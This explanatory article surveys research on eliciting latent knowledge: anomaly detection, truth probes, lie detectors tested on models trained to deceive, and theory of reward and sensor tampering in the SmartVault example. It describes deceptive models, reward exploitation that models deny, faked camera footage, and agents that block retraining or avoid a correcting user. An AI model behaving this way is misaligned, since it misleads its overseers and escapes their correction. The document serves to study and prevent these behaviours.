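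The method doesn't require anyone to find the variable for "diamond", and it involves no human answers that a reporter could imitate. But people learn only that something unusual produced the footage, not whether it was harmful. Suppose a thief sends nanobots to take the diamond, and the vault's own nanobots shoot them down, so the diamond falls back onto the pedestal. If no trusted episode involved nanobots, the method may flag this plan even though it kept the diamond safe. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critical series by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, one ARC researcher lists false alarms among the objections that worry them most.

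ARC researchers have considered detecting tampering by predicting what happens when some of a plan's steps are left out, since incomplete tampering tends to be noticeable. If the system leaves out half the steps of an honest plan, the thief may succeed, but the cameras should still agree. If it leaves out half the steps of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. But checking every subset of a 30-step plan requires more than a billion forecasts. An honest plan can also fail the test if the thief attacks the cameras, because half a defence leaves some of them exposed.

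The method also assumes that different mechanisms leave different traces. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers as a hard case. The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, computes a^n, and passes n if dividing the result by n leaves remainder a. Every prime passes, and nearly every number that passes is prime. But rare non-prime numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. One of them is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes for a different reason than primes do.

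Intermediate steps can reveal the difference for 561. When divided by 561, 2^140 leaves remainder 67, and 67² leaves remainder 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave remainder 1 are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime. But to notice this, one has to know which intermediate value to look at and what it means. A general detector would have to discover such things about networks nobody understands.

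Researchers can test detectors on networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the network behaves. The detector is given the network and a set of ordinary inputs, and has to flag any input that contains the trigger. This is easy to score because the researchers planted the trigger. In related experiments on language models trained to behave abnormally under certain conditions, detection worked much better on some models than on others.

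### Where the search for explanations stands

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs a definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in large networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had neither in 2022. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it adopted the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs by analysing its weights than by running it on random inputs. Sampling usually misses rare behaviour. If a network does something harmful on one input in a million, 1,000 random inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time.

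The goal rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) gives a first result for multilayer perceptrons (a basic kind of neural network) with randomly chosen weights. The method estimates their average output without running them, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice.

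These networks are untrained, so they contain no knowledge to elicit. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and says the step to trained networks will probably be much harder. In June 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve the method, and its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds.

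Matolcsi asks how a method could tell facts that need an explanation from facts that don't. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words often occur together, and there is little more to explain. But a method that also accepts "the model tells the truth" as a basic fact could miss a model that tells the truth only in training. In a 2026 reply in the discussion, a researcher who had returned to ARC says that ARC now aims to explain everything inside the computation and to accept only facts about the outside data as given. ARC hopes for an explanation about as large as the network itself, which would help answer most questions about the network's behaviour. The researcher admits that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still needs work, and that ARC isn't concentrating on it.

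Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes two bets behind the plan. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still believes that explanations could let developers score a system by what causes the camera to show a diamond, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanation at all is probably the main obstacle.

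## What reporters recover from today's language models

Researchers can build a simple reporter without first explaining how the model works. They train a small classifier on the model's activations and check its answers against known facts. Most of this work uses language models because researchers can easily get them to write something false. In the experiments described here, nobody trained the model to defeat the classifier, so the results show what a reporter can recover under fairly easy conditions.

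### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To train one to recognise truth, researchers run the model on many statements, label each statement true or false, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token. If h is this list of numbers, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Logistic regression fits w and b to bring p close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Both methods leave the model's own parameters unchanged.

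A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't do much computation. If it accurately classifies new statements as true or false, the model probably already represents truth, or something that usually goes along with truth.

Many studies score probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets every pair backwards scores 0.

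AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who acts on a probe's output has to choose one. Balanced accuracy measures how well the probe classifies answers at that threshold. For a lie detector, it is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers let through. A probe can rank answers fairly well and still have poor balanced accuracy because its threshold is badly chosen.

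### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on people's answers may learn their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It turns the consistency check between a statement and its negation into a training method:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
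2. Record the activations for both versions. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. Train a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and minimise [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is smallest when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

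On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and his co-authors also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS applied to the same model stayed above 80%. The wrong answers didn't mislead most of the other models, so this part of the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

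Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without detecting knowledge. The probe can instead track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the feature is present and the reverse if it is absent. The two probabilities then always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible.

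This proves that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. The researchers therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review, many CCS probes learned to detect the word perfectly, and accuracy at telling whether the review was positive fell to chance.

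In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the one in the review. When the prompt described only her general position on a topic, almost half the CCS probes still learned her opinion for the cases it affected. Alice's role is like the overseer's in the SmartVault. The model represented both what the review said and what somebody thought of it, and the method found whichever was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is the wording, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

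### Right answers inside models that give wrong ones

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 "quirky" models whose answers differ from their knowledge in a controlled way, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for instance, the model accepts a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit is one too high.

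The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that reads the correct answer and a probe that reads what the model is about to output score the same on Alice's questions but differently on Bob's.

The study measures how much of the gap between two reference probes a method recovers. The lower reference is a probe that has learned Bob's errors, with an average AUROC of 0.53. The upper reference is a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, with an average of 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 75% of the gap, or an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions weren't harder than those in training. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when trained on both characters' questions.

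Probes could read the correct answer almost as well when the model was about to give a wrong answer as when it was about to give a right one. Even at the last layer, probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.862 in Bob's prompts and 0.867 in Alice's. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts transferred best from the middle layers and less predictably from later ones.

Mallen and colleagues also tried simple anomaly detection. They recorded the scores of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and flagged new questions whose scores fell far from it. The method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of bad behaviour to learn from.

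Some features of this design help the probe. The fine-tuning taught each model to answer correctly for Alice, so there was knowledge to find, and nothing rewarded the model for hiding it. In the addition dataset, the name comes after the sum, so the model processes the whole sum before it reaches the name that determines whose answer to give.

The four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* are closer to the SmartVault. In the code version of the vault, the classifier learns from 5,000 trusted examples, where the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted examples without true labels. In 10% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is present when it is gone. The classifier should score these examples below those where the diamond is really there, but it may learn only to predict whether all three measurements will be positive,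 as a human simulator would.

Another dataset consists of stories about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are what an auditor would find by looking at the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions, and in some stories the AI fakes all three. GPT-4 predicts these findings and also labels whether the money is really there, so the dataset's ground truth is GPT-4's interpretation of each story.

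The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. In the vault dataset, the task was easy for a classifier trained on the true labels, so the model could distinguish real diamonds from fake ones. The difficulty was getting it to do so without those labels.

### Knowing what the model believes

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. To test a lie detector, they also need to know what the model believes, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

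Apparent deception can have simpler explanations. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting on reflex, much as an opossum plays dead. Other models may be writing fiction. For example, one test prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and expression, which suggests it treated the prompt as a writing exercise.

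A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning. If its belief had changed, this claim wasn't a lie. In another test, the user said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon and demanded a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. This explanation makes it unlikely that the model was trying to mislead the user.

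People usually work out beliefs from actions and desires. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes food is there. With language models, researchers are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires. In ordinary conversation, a model's words are its only actions, so researchers have nothing else to check them against. Smith and colleagues suggest that models which use tools or write software may give better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words.

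One workaround is to use the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and label an answer deceptive if the reasoning states an intention to deceive. The authors consider this sound for current models. But every deceptive example would then contain a written statement of that intention, so the test couldn't show whether a detector would catch deception that the model never wrote down. The authors claim only that nobody can yet properly test whether today's detectors would catch strategic deception, not that the detectors would fail.

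A reporter for the SmartVault avoids part of this problem because it answers questions about the diamond, and people can sometimes check the answers. The problem returns when an answer is wrong. If the reporter reports that the diamond is safe after a theft, either the predictor never represented the theft or the reporter mistranslated that representation. People need to know what the predictor represented to tell which happened.

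### Detectors tested on 31 models

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build better tests. They examined seven existing families of models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 new ones from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, keeping only training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the chain of thought.

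One of the new models believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée". To check whether the belief was more than a trained response, the researchers gave these models new tasks where the user's gender mattered only indirectly. The versions based on Qwen 3.6 used the implanted gender in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 in 60%. An earlier model of this kind, trained to believe the user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

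The study compared four detectors:

- **Apollo probe.** It reads the activations while the model gives its answer, and learns from prompts that tell the model to be honest or deceptive.
- **Did-You-Lie probe.** It asks "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activations at the yes or no, whichever the model says.
- **Unrelated questions.** This detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions that have nothing to do with the answer.
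- **Chain-of-thought judge.** Another language model reads the reasoning and the answer, and rates how likely it is that the model lied.

The researchers first tested prompted lies on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told it to lie or be honest. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, performance dropped sharply for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. The table gives medians, with the same base models for comparison:

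| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked trained lies above honest answers in many pairs, but its threshold, which was set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated them much better than chance. The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected the training examples for beliefs that are visible in the reasoning.

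The cause of the drop seems to differ between detectors. The Did-You-Lie probe did well when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did badly on this task even when the model was only prompted. The models in the table come from two closely related versions of Qwen, so other models could give different results.

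The original study of the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues also found an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. After they fixed it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

They distinguish a weak hope, that detectors help as one tool among many, from a strong hope, that detectors support confident claims about what a model believes. Their best probe on GLM 5.1, another of the models tested, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Suppose it catches 91% of lies and passes 91% of honest answers, and that 10 answers in 1,000 are lies. It would flag about 9 lies along with 89 honest answers. This might help decide what to investigate, but it is far from the strong hope.

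### Answers given in character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whose beliefs a probe follows when the model plays a character. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, the model answered once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a party member from Orwell's *1984*.

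The researchers define the model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They count any answer that contradicts this belief as a lie, even in role-play, because it may mislead a user either way. Smith and his co-authors doubt that role-play involves deceptive intent, so they might label the same answers differently.

Most of the probes seemed to work in the first test, but they could have succeeded just by detecting which prompt came before the answer, because every true answer followed the ordinary assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt. In a stricter test, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built tests in which the true answer lacks something that usually accompanies truth. For instance, when a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the correct answer, "(13)",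 breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
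| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 means the probe ranked the wrong but obedient answer higher in almost 97% of pairs. Models' true answers usually also follow instructions, so these probes had apparently learned to detect obedience along with truth. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.5 on this test, and the exception ranked every pair in the wrong order on another test.

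The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data includes questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, but the labels still follow the facts. Its perfect score on the instruction test is therefore unsurprising, but it also did well on the characters, which weren't in its training data. Better training data made a large difference here because people already knew the right answers and could guess what the probe was detecting instead of truth.

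Other such confusions may remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests of this kind, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues expect their own probe to have undiscovered weaknesses too.

### Reporters that answer in words

A probe outputs a single number for a single question, but Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, built a reporter that can explain its answer. They add a small set of weights, called an adapter, which they leave off while the model responds and then switch on when they insert a request for a review. The model, now acting as an "honest persona", describes any misconduct in its response and gives a verdict of pass or fail. Training the adapter can't change the original response, because the adapter is off while the model produces it.

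They tested this on a Llama model that researchers had trained to exploit made-up preferences of the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. One preference was for mentioning the populations of countries, even when irrelevant. Outsiders could not know about these preferences, so a reviewer who read only the response had to guess.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
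|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama model that reads the response | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter active over the whole conversation | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter active only after the response | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The reviews often named the exact preference, which the adapter's training data never mentioned. The average was also 96.0% when the researchers left out every training topic related to this kind of exploitation. They ran each version once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the request.

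The last row comes closest to a reporter that reads an existing latent state, because the adapter leaves the activations for the response unchanged. In the most accurate version, by contrast, the adapted model processes the whole conversation again. Even in the last row, the model might recognise the preference by rereading its own text, using what it learned in training, rather than by reading what it computed while writing. Dietz and colleagues suggest training the persona to report the model's intentions before it sees the response, which would help separate these explanations.

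They also recognise the risk of a human simulator, which here would imitate an outside reviewer, so they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the reviews and showed it the hidden prompts that had encouraged good or bad behaviour. This makes the persona less likely to imitate an uninformed reviewer, though they accept that it still relies on some shortcuts. The persona did very badly at detecting invented statistics unless they trained it on that topic, perhaps because the model doesn't always represent an invented figure as false.

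Another kind of reporter is a separate language model that takes the first model's activations as input and answers questions about them. LatentQA and activation oracles are two examples. This reporter could answer many questions without a new probe for each, but people still have to train it on questions whose answers they know. Cooney and colleagues consider activation oracles a possible source of evidence about beliefs, but say that reliable and general evidence is hard to obtain in practice.

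Simpler methods can work better than reading activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. The most effective way to uncover it was starting the model's reply for it and letting it continue, which often revealed the secret. This wouldn't work on a predictor that outputs only video, since it writes no reply.

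### Facts and judgements of value

A human-value reporter may also have to report whether an outcome is good, and these studies provide weaker evidence on that. In several of them, the task is to classify a film review as positive or negative, so the correct answer is the reviewer's opinion of the film. In the Alice experiment, the probes found a second person's opinion instead. Neither result shows how the model itself would evaluate the film, if it does so at all.

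The honest persona gives verdicts on matters such as flattery and unethical instructions. But it learned them from Claude's reviews, so they may reflect Claude's standards rather than any assessment the model had already made. In many cases, the persona described the exploited preference correctly, then argued that exploiting it was legitimate and passed the response. An overseer who read the description would have learned what happened, but a planner that used only the verdict would have accepted the response.

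Testing for the model's own assessment is harder than testing for factual knowledge. Von Klinski and colleagues could drop every question on which the ordinary assistant was factually wrong, but there is no similar check for "Is this a good outcome?" Researchers could define the model's assessment as whatever the assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. But developers train assistants partly on human approval, so even an accurate reading might reflect an opinion learned from people.

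Such an opinion could still be useful if it took hidden harm into account. A test could describe a plan whose harm the model can infer but an observer in the story can't see, then check whether a probe for harm tracks the harm or the observer's approval. None of these studies includes that test, and the Alice experiment gives some reason to expect that a probe could track the observer's approval.

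## When scoring by the model's beliefs removes the incentive to deceive

In the experiments with probes, a wrong reading benefited nobody. In the SmartVault, the planner scores each plan by the reporter's answers, so a wrong reading can make a bad plan win. The argument that such scoring removes the incentive to deceive has four premises:

1. The predictor's latent state tracks the facts, including those the camera misses.
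2. The reporter translates that state correctly.
3. The planner's score depends on the reports and not on what the overseer sees.
4. The planner cannot raise its score by changing the latent state or the reporter.

If all four hold, covering the lens with a photograph during a theft brings the planner no benefit and only adds a cost.

Developers can decide how to compute the score, but the overseer may still affect the outcome in other ways. Suppose the safest plan fills the vault with foam for a week, and the owner would have the foam removed if they saw it. Fake footage of a normal room keeps the owner away, which makes the diamond safer. An honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" then gives the deceptive plan a high score. The overseer also has to ask "Is the camera showing the room?" and lower the score of any plan where the answer is no.

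### The delusion box

Researchers first studied this argument for agents that might fool themselves. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define a delusion box as any mechanism that lets an agent directly change its own observations. The environment produces an observation oₑ, the box applies a function d, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ). The agent chooses d as part of each action. Initially, the box passes observations on unchanged.

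An agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 as part of its observations can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to having the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it sooner. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is about 67%, and the agent can explore until P exceeds it.

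Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would show itself the shortest sequence that counts as success, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge is the only one that wouldn't use the box constantly, because signals it programmed teach it little about the world.

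A deluded agent may still be harmful. "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" argues that, in a special case where the environment can rewrite the agent's program, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent that only tries to survive, because its reward is guaranteed as long as nothing changes its program.

### Hibbard's proposal

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2011) proposes scoring what the agent's model represents instead of what the agent observes. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be well rather than to look well. He therefore has a reason to avoid anything that would give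 him a false picture of them.

One of his two worked examples uses a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it knows the next value on three of every four steps and guesses on the other, so its average score is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If it keeps the delusion box on, it can't see the variable and averages 0.5. The score depends on the variable itself, so the agent gains nothing by showing itself false values.

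In the other example, the agent has to match a variable that it never observes but can infer from two others that it does observe. The usual pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so the agent has to keep watching to maintain a good estimate.

Hibbard points out that the calculation has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. Otherwise, the agent couldn't account for an action that would stop it from seeing the environment. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor assigns a 0.1 probability to the diamond being in the vault after a plan that covers the lens, and the camera then shows a diamond. A model with a record of covering the lens still assigns 0.1, while a model with only the footage might assign 0.97.

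This follows from a rule of probability. If a model updates its beliefs correctly, its present belief equals the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A planner that uses this model and expects the diamond to be stolen can't also expect the model to become convinced that the diamond is safe. The rule doesn't protect the score if a plan can erase the record of what the system did and the score uses whatever the model believes afterwards.

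Hibbard's examples don't prove that every agent of this kind avoids delusion. His method also needs the agent to match a description of what to value, such as "John Smith is healthy", to something in the model it learns. He accepts that the description may match nothing, which is the ontology problem again.

The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems than self-delusion. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This is true, but a powerful search makes small inaccuracies more dangerous, because a planner that picks the best-rated of thousands of plans tends to pick ones that the predictor overrates. An honest reporter would repeat the predictor's mistake, and the owner would wrongly believe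 that the diamond was safe even though no part of the system had hidden anything.

### Fake diamonds on a grid

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021; first released in 2019) studies the conditions under which such proposals work. It examines two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. The agent can change the reward function, the program that calculates the reward, or it can change the information that program receives. In the SmartVault, the reporter and the rule that scores its answers together act as the reward function.

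Their example of false information is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only the four squares above and to the right of it. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Each visit to one special square adds a fake diamond to its view, and another square adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

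The paper uses causal influence diagrams, as Friedl and colleagues did, to look for instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. The diagrams can rule out such a goal but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow only means that one variable may affect another. Claim 6 is therefore that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with the information its reward function receives.

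The incentive to deceive is weaker when the agent and the reward function share a camera, because faking the camera's view also hides things the agent needs to see. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can tamper with that one and keep its own view clear. In the SmartVault, the system could easily tamper with the owner's camera in this way if it had other sensors.

According to Claim 7, a reward function with access to the full history of actions and observations can avoid the problem if some fixed policy reliably does the task. On the grid, the function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which pushes the diamond into place. But anyone who could write this reward function could more easily program the behaviour directly. Everitt and colleagues want a reward function that can detect success and leave the agent to find an efficient way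 to achieve it.

They therefore turn to Hibbard's idea of basing rewards on beliefs. A belief state summarises the parts of the history that a model uses to predict what it will observe next. It can't contain more information than the full history, but it is shorter and includes everything the agent uses to plan. One version of their belief-based agent chooses its next action as follows:

1. For each possible policy, use the current predictive model to forecast the belief states that would follow.
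2. Score those belief states with the current reward function and add up the scores.
3. Take the next action from the policy with the highest average total.

This can work on the grid because the agent's view starts out clear and the agent can clear it again later. Training a model to predict future observations therefore rewards it for tracking the real diamond's location, even while fakes cover the view. If the fakes were permanent and the real diamond never affected another observation, training would not reward this tracking.

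The reward function can also require clear evidence by giving reward only when the agent is nearly certain that the task is done. Suppose it gives reward only when the agent's later belief that the diamond is in place is at least 0.95. If the agent now gives a plan a 0.1 chance of putting the diamond there, the rule about average beliefs limits the plan's chance of earning the reward to 0.1/0.95, or about 10.5%.

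### When the predictive model changes

More training can change how a predictor represents a belief without making the predictor less accurate. In the paper's example, one model represents 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If state 1 is "the diamond is in the vault" and the reward function uses the first number, then under the first encoding a plan that protects the diamond with 90% probability scores 0.9, and a plan that loses it with 90% probability scores 0.1. If training changes the encoding to the second one, these scores swap, and the planner starts to prefer the plan that will probably lose the diamond.

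An agent can treat such changes in two ways when it plans. A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes into account that its later choices will follow its later predictive model. It can foresee that the new encoding would lead it to choose thefts, which score badly under its present model and reward function. Claim 8 is that this agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, for example by blocking further training. It could also keep its objective by making sure the reward function changes to match the new encoding.

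A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its present model will choose all its future actions, so a later change to the model doesn't affect the scores it calculates now. Claim 9 is that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. Its behaviour can still change when the encoding does. The agent has no reason to resist a new encoding, but if that encoding reverses the scores, the agent will follow the reversed scores until the developers also update the reporter.

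The choice between a TI-considering and a TI-ignoring agent depends on whether developers are more worried about accidental changes or about an agent that resists correction. In another version of the grid, the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits a user who corrects it. A TI-considering agent that plans with its current reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. The equivalent TI-ignoring agent doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

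Claims 8 and 9 assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The model is no longer private if an overseer inspects it and acts on what they find. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is likely to cooperate.

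The reward function changes if people keep teaching it, and the planner may then gain by influencing what it learns. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess agent that isn't sure whether it should win. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. It can also reach a neutral position worth 0 in either case. Under its present beliefs, the expected value of losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should choose the neutral position.

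But suppose the agent can lose the game and set its reward sensor to show 1. If it treats this reward as genuine evidence, it will conclude that losing is worth +1. An agent that scores plans by what it will believe afterwards therefore gives this plan a value of 1 and chooses it. The paper's solution is to allow only actions for which the agent expects to see each reward with the probability that its present beliefs about the goal imply. Tampering would make a reward of 1 certain, but the agent's present beliefs give that reward only a 1/3 chance in a lost game, so the rule excludes the plan. A reporter that keeps learning from the owner's answers could create the same problem if the planner counts on the effects of misleading the owner.

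### The reporter has to interpret the beliefs correctly

Claim 9 alone doesn't establish that belief-based rewards prevent tampering. Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the reward function must be able to infer accurately from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. If it can't, the agent may gain by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. They argue that belief states are interpretable at least in principle, because the agent has no reason to tamper with its predictive model, so the meaning of those states stays stable. But someone still has to find the right interpretation, which is the problem ELK addresses.

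A human simulator shows why this condition is essential. It takes the latent state as its input, so scoring plans by its answers counts as a belief-based reward. But its answers depend only on what people would see, even if the latent state is perfectly accurate and the planner leaves the predictor and the reporter alone.

Suppose a report that the diamond is safe pays 1, guarding the diamond costs 0.3, and faking the footage costs 0.1. Assume that guarding always works and that the fake always fools people. These are the planner's scores after costs:

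| Plan | Scored by a direct translator | Scored by a human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing while a thief takes it on camera | 0 | 0 |
| Let the thief take it and fake the footage | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The fake scores worst of the three plans with the direct translator but best with the human simulator, as it did when people rated the footage themselves. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training which produced a human simulator would put developers "back to incentivizing the SmartVault to tamper with sensors".

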